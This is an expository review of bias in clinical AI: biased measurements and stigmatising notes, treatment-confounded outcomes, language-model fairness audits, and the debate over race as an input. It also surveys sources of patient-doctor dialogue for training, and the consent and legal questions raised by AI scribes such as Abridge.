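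A model receives the same oximeter reading of 94% for both patients, with nothing in that number to show that one is three times as likely to be dangerously short of oxygen. A blood measurement would correct the error, but only patients who seemed ill enough have one. The error can also enter the labels for sepsis, because the SOFA score, which helps to define sepsis, includes a measure of oxygen, and researchers often substitute the oximeter reading when there is no blood measurement. One academic respondent in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* cites several studies in which SOFA mispredicted deaths in a way that would divert resources away from Black patients.

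The wording of doctors' notes can also express doubt or blame. In 2022 Sun and colleagues examined notes on 18,459 patients in Chicago and found that the odds of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant", in the record were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether such wording changes the decisions of nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then reworded some phrases without changing the clinical facts. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". A single such sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and adding more increased the effect. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment the most.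 Wording affected the decisions far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race, which Huang and colleagues varied across 128 versions of each case.

Their scale gives the top score to the most intensive option, which is not always the best care, so a lower score does not prove that a patient would be harmed. The remedies they tried only partly worked. Letting the models reason at length reduced the effect. Having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because the models did not recognise much of the loaded language.

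Huang and colleagues gave notes to models that had already been trained, rather than training models on them. The closest evidence on training comes from *Hurtful Words*, a 2020 study in which Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on MIMIC-III notes and used it for more than 50 prediction tasks. The model was often more accurate for the majority group when patients were compared by gender, language, ethnicity or insurance. The study did not separate the effect of stigmatising language from the effects of unequal testing or small groups. Isolating the effect of language would require training one copy of a model on the original notes and another on neutral rewrites, and no one seems to have done this with hospital notes. The risk is clearer for a model that learns to write notes, because it is trained to write "insists" wherever the doctors did.

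### Good outcomes that depended on treatment

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on records of pneumonia patients, hoping to identify those who could safely stay at home. Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one of the models had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct for patients who would receive that care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous.

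The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it because nobody could see what similar patterns it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that displays the effect of each input as a curve. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. A doctor can correct such a curve by hand, but only after recognising that it is wrong. A difference in treatment between ethnic groups would be harder to spot, because few doctors would know what the curve should look like.

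The problem is greater when a model recommends treatment. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", which learned doses of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from the records of 17,083 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The model divided each stay into four-hour steps and used reinforcement learning, which searches for the choices most likely to lead to a reward, in this case the patient's survival. In records from other hospitals, deaths were least common among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the model recommended.

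This comparison does not show that the recommended doses caused the better survival. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, so a policy that usually recommends moderate doses will differ most from the treatment given to people who were likely to die anyway. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences in illness, but not for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose.

The usual way to evaluate a new policy on old records is to give more weight to patients whose treatment matched it. Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Nature Medicine* in 2019 that this can leave very little usable data. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors agree with the policy at each step with probability 0.9, and the steps are independent, the share of patients treated as the policy recommends throughout is

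0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

With agreement of 0.5, about one patient in 262,000 would have followed the policy, so a database of 17,083 patients would probably contain none. The estimate would then depend on a few partial matches or on a model of what would have happened.

Later studies have addressed narrower questions. In *JAMA* in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide only when to start one drug, vasopressin, which means far more patients had received care that matched the policy. Their evidence is still observational, so the doctors' unrecorded reasons could explain the result. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the policy or usual care would remove that doubt.

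### Language models and patients who differ only in description

Researchers can look for bias in a finished model by giving it the same case twice and changing only the patient's race, sex or circumstances. In such tests, two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, recommended different pain treatment for different combinations of race and gender. More recent results are mixed.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on short cases of patients in pain. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, and compared each patient with a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. On cases written by clinicians, pain ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale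 in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results were less precise. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Their study also shows how an audit can find bias that is not there. Language models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, and one model gave a different pain rating in 35% of repeated pairs. Auditors have to measure this background rate before attributing a change to the patient's race. They can also mistake the effect of one name for bias against a group. Nearly all of the slight gap between one model's pain ratings for White men and its higher ratings for everyone else came from patients called Greg Baker, while patients called Todd Walsh got about the same ratings as the other groups. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since the same White man received the high opioid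 dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

Other recent audits did find differences. Young and Matthews cite one in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions, and another in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions. Few audits report the background rate of changed answers, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swapped gender in emergency cases, found bias concentrated against older women, which does not match the known bias in human emergency care. It cautions that its figures measure disagreement between a model's answers, not harm to patients.

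Social history seems to affect models more than race does. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that mentioning a history of substance use changed 26.4% of one model's triage decisions, mostly to a less urgent level. Stating that the patient had no such history changed 13.1%, so perhaps half of the effect came from mentioning substance use at all.

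Kusner and Loftus, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that experiments like these can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name. A real patient's record may also contain fewer tests, a wrong oxygen reading and a doubtful note, all of which stay the same when a researcher changes one word. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes should repeat the paired tests afterwards, because the original model's results may no longer hold.

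### Better labels and audits by group

Changing the label has the strongest evidence of the available remedies, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured its effect on who would get help. The new label still needs checking, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, which makes people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar are a useful comparison, though they too exist only for patients who were tested. Developers can compare labels before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the data in the cost example, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels.

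A subgroup audit compares a model's performance across groups of patients, but it can miss the same errors. Najafi and colleagues audited their readmission model, whose inputs include race and insurance, on 85,040 MIMIC-IV admissions.

| Group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| White | 0.727 |
| Black | 0.753 |
| Hispanic | 0.773 |
| Under 40 | 0.792 |
| 85 and over | 0.668 |

The model's rankings are at least as accurate for minority patients as for White patients, and least accurate for the oldest patients. But its label counts only returns to the same Boston hospital, so someone who went elsewhere, or who could not get care at all, is counted as a success. If this happens more often in one group, the audit cannot detect it, because it compares the predictions with the same incomplete label. The algorithm that predicted cost would also have passed this kind of audit.

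AUROC also doesn't measure how well a model works when a hospital acts on the same risk threshold for every patient. A model could rank the patients within each group perfectly while greatly underestimating the risk for everyone in one group. An audit should therefore report, for each group, the share of cases missed, the share of alerts that are correct, and whether the predicted risks match the observed rates.

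### The dispute over race as an input

The cost algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, so the simplest remedy, removing race from a model's inputs, is not always enough. Postcode, insurance and past use of care all carry some of the same information. Researchers disagree about whether a model should use race explicitly.

Critics often cite a 2009 formula that estimated kidney function from a blood test, age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A White patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would have an estimate of 20.9 and would not. American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021, and since 2023 transplant hospitals have had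 to restore the waiting time that Black patients lost. The critics argue that race is a social category covering people of very different ancestry, and that a fixed multiplier treats the effects of unequal living conditions as biology.

Defenders of using race in medical models, including the economist Charles Manski, reply that ignoring information that predicts a patient's outcome leads to worse decisions for that patient. The old kidney function multiplier had a basis in data, since Black participants in the original studies had higher measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same blood test result. In 2023 Khor and colleagues found that a model of bowel cancer recurrence that left out race missed more recurrences among Hispanic patients than among White patients, and a missed recurrence can leave a patient without the follow-up she needs. Adding race to the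 model reduced the problem.

The answer depends partly on the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for leaving out an input. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded proxy, Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome whenever Z affects the prediction and

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0, or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

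An input does harm if it predicts the record but, once the other inputs are known, either does not predict the truth or predicts it in the opposite direction. The testing example meets this condition because group membership predicts a recorded diagnosis but not the disease. A model given group membership predicts 8% and 5%, which are 2 and 5 points too low. A model without it predicts 6.5% for everyone, which is 3.5 points too low. Leaving out the group reduces the average squared error slightly, from 14.5 to 12.25, but both models still substantially underestimate how common the disease is.

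The case for including race in a model is stronger when the label is a direct measurement that everyone received than when it depends on who got care. A developer usually cannot tell from the records alone which kind of label they have, because that would require knowing the true outcome. Even when race improves predictions, it may be a proxy for something the hospital could record instead, such as income or exposure to pollution.

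### Why equal error rates can conflict

Another remedy is to require that a model make the same kinds of errors equally often in every group. A model can meet this requirement by getting worse for the patients it worked best for. Pfohl and colleagues note that forcing equal performance often improves the model for no group and can make the predicted risks less accurate for all of them.

There is also a mathematical limit, which Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova described in 2016. When a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally cannot have both equally reliable predictions and equal error rates across the two groups. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, with 1,000 patients in each. If the model catches 80% of cases and half of its alerts are right in both groups, it wrongly flags 160 of the 800 healthy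 patients in the first group (20%) and 80 of the 900 in the second (about 9%).

| | Disease rate 20% | Disease rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Alerts that are right | 160 of 320 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

Healthy people in the first group are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. This follows from the disease rates. If p is the disease rate, s the share of cases caught and v the share of alerts that are right, then

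false-alarm rate = s × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

If a model catches the same share of cases in both groups and the same share of its alerts are right, but the condition is more common in one group, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless every alert is right or the model catches no cases. The developer could raise the second group's false-alarm rate to 20% by flagging 100 more healthy people, but then only 80 of that group's 260 alerts (31%) would be right.

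The choice should depend on what an alert leads to. If it leads to extra nursing, the worst error is missing a sick patient, so the share of cases caught should be equal across patient groups. If it leads to a risky procedure, unnecessary alerts do more harm, so the false-alarm rate should take priority.

Before making that choice, a hospital should find out whether the true disease rates differ. In the testing example, the true rate was 10% in both groups, but the recorded rates of 8% and 5% would have made it look as if there were a conflict. The hospital could test a random sample of 500 patients from each group, whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test. This would estimate each rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, which is enough to show that 5% is too low for group B, but not that 8% is too low for group A.

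## Choosing a source of patient-doctor dialogue

Hospital records seldom include conversations, so developers need another source of dialogue to train a model that drafts notes from speech, takes patients' histories or answers their questions. They can scrape text from online consultation sites, ask people to act out consultations, have a language model write them, or record real ones. A model fine-tuned on any of these sources learns the speakers' habits as well as the medical content.

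A real exchange about chest pain shows what those habits can look like. During a Covid lockdown, a 39-year-old woman wrote to an online doctor about mild pain on the left side of her chest. It had come and gone for four days, and she also felt something in her upper back. Tests six months earlier had shown a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) but low haemoglobin and vitamin B12. The doctor asked whether she had heartburn but didn't wait for an answer before recommending a muscle relaxant, vitamin tablets, at least half an hour of cardio exercise a day, and weight loss, though she had not mentioned her weight. The doctor listed an ECG only near the end of the same message, after the exercise plan.

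### Text scraped from consultation sites

He, Chen and colleagues (2020) print that exchange in *MedDialog* as an example from their dataset of consultations, which they downloaded from two English-language sites, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, and the Chinese site haodf.com. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020) published the final version of the paper later that year. The English part of the dataset contains 257,454 consultations, each with one message from the patient and one from the doctor. It therefore has no examples of a doctor waiting for a patient's answer, and no record of whether the muscle relaxant helped.

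Teams that reuse patient-doctor conversations often discard most of them. The Chinese part of MedDialog has 3.4 million conversations, but *MidMed* (2023) found that short conversations were usually of poor quality and kept only those with more than four messages. None of MedDialog's English consultations is that long. *MedDG* (2020) started with over 100,000 conversations from another Chinese site and kept 17,864, after removing those that were too short, too long or contained pictures or sound. It chose digestive complaints partly because initial advice about them depends less on an examination; by that standard, chest pain would be a poor choice.

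Scraped datasets also contain repeats. *Medical Question Summarization with Entity-driven Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that a third of the samples from iCliniq (10,368 of 31,064) were repeated. If a developer splits such data at random, many of the test questions will also be in the training set.

The chatbot ChatDoctor shows how a model picks up the habits of online doctors. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on about 100,000 HealthCareMagic conversations. They removed very short conversations automatically and wrong answers by hand, but do not report how many answers they read. Some thin answers remained. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) quotes one that told a parent that a daughter had a third nipple, "or may be a puberty change", and ended "Have a good time".

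That reply also thanks the parent for writing to "Chat Doctor". No doctor on HealthCareMagic could have used that name before the model existed, so someone probably substituted it for the site's own name. The model learned the phrase and signed off "Best wishes, Chat Doctor" after telling a patient with a headache not to worry about a brain tumour.

Another patient had felt a sharp pain in the back while lifting weights. It returned with every breath, and the patient asked whether to go to urgent care. The iCliniq doctor suspected a strained muscle but advised getting immediate help if the pain significantly disturbed breathing. ChatDoctor also attributed the pain to a strain and predicted recovery within days, but left out the warning. ChatGPT recommended urgent care. Li, Li and colleagues nevertheless present the example in ChatDoctor's favour because its answer was closer to the iCliniq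 doctor's. Their main test also measured how closely each model's answers matched the meaning of the iCliniq answers. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 0.8406. A model can score higher on this test by resembling the online doctors even when they are wrong.

It is hard to establish how often doctors are wrong in online consultations. *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (2023), which includes such consultations, warns that doctors may err when patients give incomplete information and that the collection is too large for experts to check by hand. Two studies of other online advice give a rough idea. In *Towards ethical guidelines for dealing with unsolicited patient emails and giving teleadvice*, Eysenbach and Diepgen report emailing 58 doctors and webmasters in 1997 and 1998, posing as a patient with a skin problem. Half replied. Of these, 59% named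 the right diagnosis, and 31% refused to advise without seeing the skin. The other study compared doctors' answers on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's 78% of the time, according to Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*. The study used a 2023 model, so fine-tuning a current one on scraped replies may well make its advice worse.

The patients wrote to these sites for medical advice, and neither He and colleagues nor Li, Li and colleagues describe asking them about any other use of their messages. The ChatDoctor paper declares that the study involved no human participants, although it used the messages of about 100,000 people. The description of MedDialog on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, attributes all copyright to the two English-language websites, so a company that wants to train on the text may need their permission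 too. The release of *Huatuo-26M* was more cautious, as the fully open version contains only links to the consultations, and research institutions must accept a licence to get the full text.

### Acted consultations

When people act out a consultation, everyone involved can consent in advance and no patient's private information is at risk. These datasets are small because each conversation takes people's time.

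Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022), in *PriMock57*, recorded 57 mock video consultations for the British company Babylon Health. Seven clinicians played themselves, and 57 people played patients after each studied a card giving the patient's age, background, complaint and symptoms. The consultations averaged nine minutes and about 1,500 words, and the clinician wrote a note after each. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021), an earlier account of what seems to be the same collection, says that the people playing patients were Babylon employees who had signed consent forms.

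ACI-Bench (2023) pairs 207 role-played visits with notes and is a common test for ambient scribes. Among secondary sources, *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) calls the conversations naturalistic, while Mama and colleagues call them synthetic. Fareez and colleagues published a third set in 2022, with 272 simulated interviews, mostly about respiratory illness. Medical professionals played both doctor and patient, so the "patients" knew which details a doctor would want.

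*A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues for Spoken Language Processing* (Cuayáhuitl and Jang, 2026) describes MeDial-Speech, the largest of these sets, which was recorded at the University of Lincoln. The set has 111.4 hours of speech from 581 dialogues about angina, heart failure, shoulder pain and Lewy body dementia. The 325 unpaid patients all signed consent forms, and the doctors were medical students. In some sessions the student sat in another room and spoke through a robot, which repeated the words in a synthetic voice.

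There is less conversation than the hours of audio suggest. A dialogue lasts about eleven and a half minutes but contains only 531 words on average, about a third as many as in PriMock57. The robot spoke only after the student had paused for two seconds, which may partly explain the low word count. The robot sessions also have their own site-specific phrase, because the student had to say "let's move on" to end the consultation.

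In MeDial-Speech, 87% of the people who played patients were aged 18 to 24, and they could keep the printed description of their illness in front of them. A person with dementia often can't give the date when the confusion began, as someone playing a patient can by reading from a sheet, and a relative may do much of the talking.

Actors also tend to answer questions without raising any of their own, because the card lists symptoms but few worries. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted what patients brought up in 417 real Chinese online consultations and found 2,759 items, about 6.6 per consultation, including questions, corrections, new facts and reactions to the doctor's plan. One patient who had undergone kidney cancer surgery asked whether postponing a scan could mean finding a recurrence later, then worried about radiation when the doctor proposed more frequent scans.

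In an acted version of the chest pain exchange, the actor's card would give the woman's age, where the pain was and "four days". The doctor would have nine minutes to ask about breathlessness, exertion, smoking and family heart disease, and would wait for each answer. This would be a much better example of history taking than the scraped reply. But the actor would not be frightened, and no husband would interrupt to say she had been sweating in the night. The actor would also have to guess about breathlessness if the card did not mention it.

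### Generated dialogue

A language model can write thousands of consultations in a day. In the simplest method, the developer gives the model a clinical note and asks for the conversation that could have led to it. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) names NoteChat as an example. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners* used dialogues to study doctors' orders but left out NoteChat because so many of its dialogues were of low quality.

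Pairs made this way can teach an ambient scribe to invent facts or leave out relevant ones. If the note records a blood pressure of 150/90 that the generated conversation never mentions, a model trained to write the note from the conversation learns to add a blood pressure that nobody mentioned. If the generating model adds that the woman's pain began while she was gardening, the note will not contain this, and the scribe learns to omit a relevant detail. A developer can check for both problems by listing the facts in each note and dialogue and comparing the lists.

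CoRPS-Dial, published in October 2026, starts from patient profiles instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, describe four steps:

1. They recorded 256 consenting patients with suspected coronary heart disease as they gave their history before seeing a cardiologist. From each transcript they extracted a profile of the patient's age, symptoms, emotional state and way of speaking, and of who did the talking.
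2. They varied the profiles, changing ages by up to five years and drawing the other features at random from the whole set. This produced 5,120 profiles.
3. One model played the doctor and worked through a tree of questions based on clinical guidelines. Another played the patient according to the profile.
4. Fixed rules and a third model checked each dialogue, and a model rewrote the weak passages.

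The result was 9,714 dialogues, about 38 for every real patient. Random drawing can produce a profile with a combination of symptoms that no real patient had. The patient model also makes up an answer whenever the doctor asks about something the profile doesn't cover. The rules catch contradictions within a dialogue, but not invented facts that are consistent with the rest of it.

The generated conversations are also more alike than the real ones. Real dialogues had an average of 34 turns, with a standard deviation of 12. Generated ones had an average of 42, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and their turns were more than 50% longer. Li, Guo and colleagues had already removed some of the unevenness before generation began by cutting hesitations and small talk from the real transcripts. Their examples of remarks to delete include a patient telling the doctor about a happy event at home.

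Asking a model for untidy speech does not necessarily produce realistic speech. Mama and colleagues had a model describe the same symptoms at three levels of "noise". At the medium level, a patient with irritated skin says "I'm like a leaf in the wind", recalls a childhood sunburn and chuckles. This sounds theatrical, unlike the speech of a patient who can't remember when the rash started.

Human experts' scores show such differences more clearly than models' scores do. Three experts rated 50 real and 50 generated CoRPS-Dial dialogues on four qualities, each out of ten. The real dialogues averaged between 9.67 and 10, and the generated ones between 7.51 and 8.49. A language model gave both groups between 8.4 and 9.2. The quality-control model's scores were further from the experts'. It gave real dialogues an average of only 7.2, which Li, Guo and colleagues used as the pass mark.

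A language model used as a judge may rate generated dialogue higher than human dialogue. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) compared 240 practice exams acted by French medical students with dialogues from four language models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the dialogues from three of the four models as more natural than the students' and gave its own the highest mark.

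In the CoRPS-Dial version of the chest pain exchange, the woman might be 36 and also have a cough. She would answer some twenty questions in full sentences about the pain, her past illnesses, her risk factors and her family, in the guideline's order. The dialogue would end without advice, because the real conversations it is based on were only meant to collect information.

### Does generated dialogue train models as well as real dialogue?

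Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture of their real and generated dialogues and measured how much of the key medical information each model collected from a patient.

| Model | Key information collected before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 16.5% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 29.3% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 36.2% | 23.2% |

Two models improved considerably, but one got worse, and its share of repeated questions rose from 28% to 67%. Only LLaMA learned to end a consultation when it had enough information, and it did so about half the time.

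The experiment cannot separate the effect of the generated dialogues from that of the 256 real ones, because no model was trained on the real ones alone. The paper also does not mention keeping all the dialogues derived from one patient together in either the training set or the test set. A fair comparison would require training one copy of a model on the real dialogues, a second on the generated ones and a third on both, then testing all three on new patients at another hospital.

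A 2022 study suggests that real conversations are useful training data for note drafting. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues compared four ways of writing notes for their acted consultations, scoring each by how many words its notes shared with the clinician's. A summariser fine-tuned on 8,000 real consultations and their notes scored 0.31. The same summariser trained only on news articles scored 0.17, which was worse than picking 15 sentences from the transcript at random (0.19). The study did not test a summariser trained on generated consultations, and current language models write far better summaries without special training.

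### Recorded conversations with real patients

Recordings of real visits include vague speech, interruptions and comments from relatives, which the other sources lack. Few are public. Babylon kept its 8,000 transcripts private, and Cuayáhuitl and Jang know of only two speech collections with real patients, neither freely available. Patients have to agree to the recording, and their voices are hard to disguise.

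*DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026), released in August, avoids this problem by using broadcasts. The team collected 1,934 videos, totalling 557 hours, of Bangladeshi television programmes in which doctors give advice in Bengali. They took YouTube's automatic subtitles, had five people check them against the audio, removed names and places, and used a language model to work out who was speaking.

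Of the dataset's 11,789 conversations, 87% are between the doctor and the programme's host, not a patient. The 1,515 calls from patients average 3.2 turns, barely longer than the scraped consultations. Callers also know that they are on national air, so they may leave out anything embarrassing. An ethics board approved the collection, but Saha and colleagues do not describe asking the callers for permission. The dataset includes the audio, so someone who knows a caller could recognise the voice.

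A doctor on television cannot examine the caller, and this affects the advice. The doctor recommended tests or a specialist in 68% of the calls and urgent care in only 3%. Saha and colleagues asked six language models to predict the level of care from what the patient had said. The best model scored 0.463, where 1 is perfect. The task was difficult partly because models often confused routine visits with referrals, which can be hard to tell apart in a short call. A developer should not treat the television doctor's choice as the correct answer for a patient in a clinic.

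If the woman with chest pain had called the programme, she would have had perhaps two chances to speak before the doctor sent her for an ECG. In a clinic recording, she might say that it isn't really pain, more a tightness, and point to the place, but the microphone would miss the gesture. It would record silence while the doctor listened to her heart, and the finding might appear only in the note. Even real recordings can therefore train a scribe to write things that nobody said, unless doctors speak their findings aloud or the developer marks those lines in the note.

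### Languages and dialects

Most of the large collections are in English or Chinese. The earlier Bengali sets that Saha and colleagues list came from health articles and forums and had no audio. In French, there are the 240 student dialogues. A developer could translate an English set, but the patients would still describe British or American health care.

A dataset in a given language may not cover all its accents. In PriMock57, 47% of patients have British accents, 32% have other European accents and 21% have accents from elsewhere. In 2022, Amazon's medical speech recognition got 31.6% of words wrong for speakers with British accents and 37.2% for the rest. Error rates are now much lower in some settings. Bonzi and colleagues measured 7.7% on a sample of their French recordings, though all the speakers were medical students. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), a study of speech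 recognition in several countries, used PriMock57 for the United Kingdom, so 57 people, mostly aged 25 to 45, represented all British patients.

Written dialect is scarce too. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* compared how search systems handle African American Language and mainstream American English, using real HealthCareMagic questions that a machine had rewritten in the dialect, along with a set of real posts. The rewritten questions allow an exact comparison because only the dialect changes, but they may exaggerate it, as generated patients exaggerate vagueness. A hospital can find its own gaps by recording a few dozen consenting patients from each language group it serves and comparing the error rates.

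### Matching the source to the purpose

Training data are hardest to find for a model that gives advice, because none of the four sources reliably shows whether the advice it contains was right. Scraped data are still useful for their questions, which real patients wrote in their own words. A developer can keep the questions and replace the replies with new ones written by doctors, including some that ask for more information or send the patient to hospital.

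The finished model then needs a test in which the patient responds to what it says. In TeleMedBench, a simulated patient raises concerns during the consultation, and the model must make sound decisions, communicate well and record its orders correctly. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that the best model in their main comparison managed all three in 23.4% of cases.

| Purpose | Main training source | Useful additions | Main danger |
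|---|---|---|---|
| Note drafting | Recorded visits with the notes that doctors signed | Acted visits such as PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, mainly for testing | Notes containing facts that nobody spoke aloud |
| History taking | Recorded visits, or acted ones if there are too few | Generated dialogues for rare conditions, after doctors have read a sample | Patients who answer every question clearly and raise none |
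| Giving advice | Scraped questions with new answers from doctors | Recorded visits with a known outcome | Confident reassurance without an examination |

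## Recording real consultations for reuse

Hospitals that use ambient scribes already record real visits and pair each one with a note that a doctor has signed, which public dialogue collections lack. Between 20% and 30% of physicians use a scribe, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. Hospitals bought the software to save doctors time, so they mostly ask patients about using the recording to write notes, and seldom about other uses.

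### From the microphone to the vendor

Suppose the woman with pneumonia comes back for a check-up with her daughter, and the doctor records the visit on a smartphone with Abridge, an AI scribe that Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic also use. According to the HIPAA Journal, the app sends the audio to an external server, where software transcribes it and a language model drafts a note, which the doctor then corrects and adds to the patient's record.

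Two published scripts show how a doctor might ask a patient's permission before recording a consultation. In Abridge's sample wording, quoted by Sisson in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, the doctor tells the patient that a tool will record the conversation to help with the note and asks if that is okay. A longer script in the California Telehealth Resource Center's *Healthcare Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) also states that the doctor will review the note and that refusing will not affect the patient's care.

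| Stage | Who holds the data | Do the two scripts mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the conversation | Doctor's phone, then the vendor | Yes |
| Transcription on an outside company's server | Vendor | No |
| Drafting and correcting the note | Vendor, then the hospital | Yes, though only the California script mentions the correcting |
| Keeping or deleting the audio and transcript | Vendor | No |
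| Using them to improve the product | Vendor | No |

The California script also includes the statement that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation". This covers only the patient's care, but she could easily take it as a promise that nobody will use the recording for anything besides documentation.

Patients may not be able to find out how recordings of their consultations are reused. Abridge's website refers patients to their hospital's privacy notice. When Sisson checked the notice of Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that uses Abridge, it was dated 14 April 2003, the day most hospitals had to start complying with HIPAA's privacy rule. Abridge said in 2020 that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". Sisson could not find out whether it also trains on the recordings its hospital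 clients now send, and the company did not reply to his questions. The answer probably depends on whether each hospital's contract lets Abridge de-identify the recordings.

### Why a conversation is harder to de-identify than a chart

HIPAA lists voice prints as identifiers, along with fingerprints. Speaker-recognition software converts a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers that is similar each time the same person talks, then compares it with the lists for known speakers. Someone with a video of a patient speaking could therefore search an archive of recordings for her voice, even if the developer had removed every name. Other software can replace her voice with an artificial one, but disguising it thoroughly also removes some of the accent, hesitation and breathlessness that a speech model needs to learn from.

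A developer who needs only text can delete the audio, but the transcript may still contain private details about people other than the patient. Suppose a patient mentions that her son-in-law has been drinking since the brewery dismissed him. The doctor might write only "stress at home" in the notes, but the transcript keeps the full account, and the son-in-law was not there to object. A neighbour might recognise the story even with names and places removed.

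Speech recognition garbles names. If it transcribes "Teresa Okafor" as "Teresa, okay for", name-detection software has no surname to find, but a colleague of hers could probably still work out who she is. Patients also sometimes ask a doctor not to write something down. A doctor taking notes by hand can agree, but if an AI scribe is running, the remark has already gone to the vendor.

### One-party and all-party consent

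American federal law and most states let people record a conversation they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Under this one-party rule, the doctor's own consent is enough. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, have all-party laws, which require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. In those states, the doctor must ask the patient, any relative in the room and anyone listening by phone.

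The California guide says that doctors must get explicit consent at every visit. Oral consent is enough if the doctor documents it and the hospital uses the recording tool only for documentation in treatment or its own operations. A sign in the waiting room is not enough, and complying with HIPAA does not replace consent. A hospital that also lets the vendor use the recordings to train its products cannot safely rely on the guide's advice that oral consent is enough.

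Judges in California have disagreed about whether a vendor's software is the client's tool, like a tape recorder, or an outsider listening in. Some ask whether the vendor acts purely as an extension of its client, while others ask whether it is capable of using the conversation for its own benefit. A federal judge applied the capability test to Google's customer-service software in February 2025, as Goodwin (2025) reports. Another judge did the same that August in a case described in Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). These rulings only let the claims go ahead. If courts applied the capability test to AI scribes, a vendor could count as an eavesdropper even if it had never trained on the recordings.

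### The lawsuits over Abridge

In the first of four recent suits, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego on 26 November 2025. The complaint alleges that Sharp had been using Abridge to record visits since April without telling patients (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The plaintiff says he found out by reading the notes of his July appointment. He also alleges that the software added statements to charts saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". He says the clinic apologised and told him that the vendor might keep the file for about a month.

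Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025) describes the suit's legal theory that a hospital breaks the law by capturing the audio and sending it out, even if no person ever listens. By the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The suit seeks $5,000 per violation under the state's penal code, which would come to $500 million for 100,000 patients with one violation each. Sharp declined to comment, and the case was still open in April 2026.

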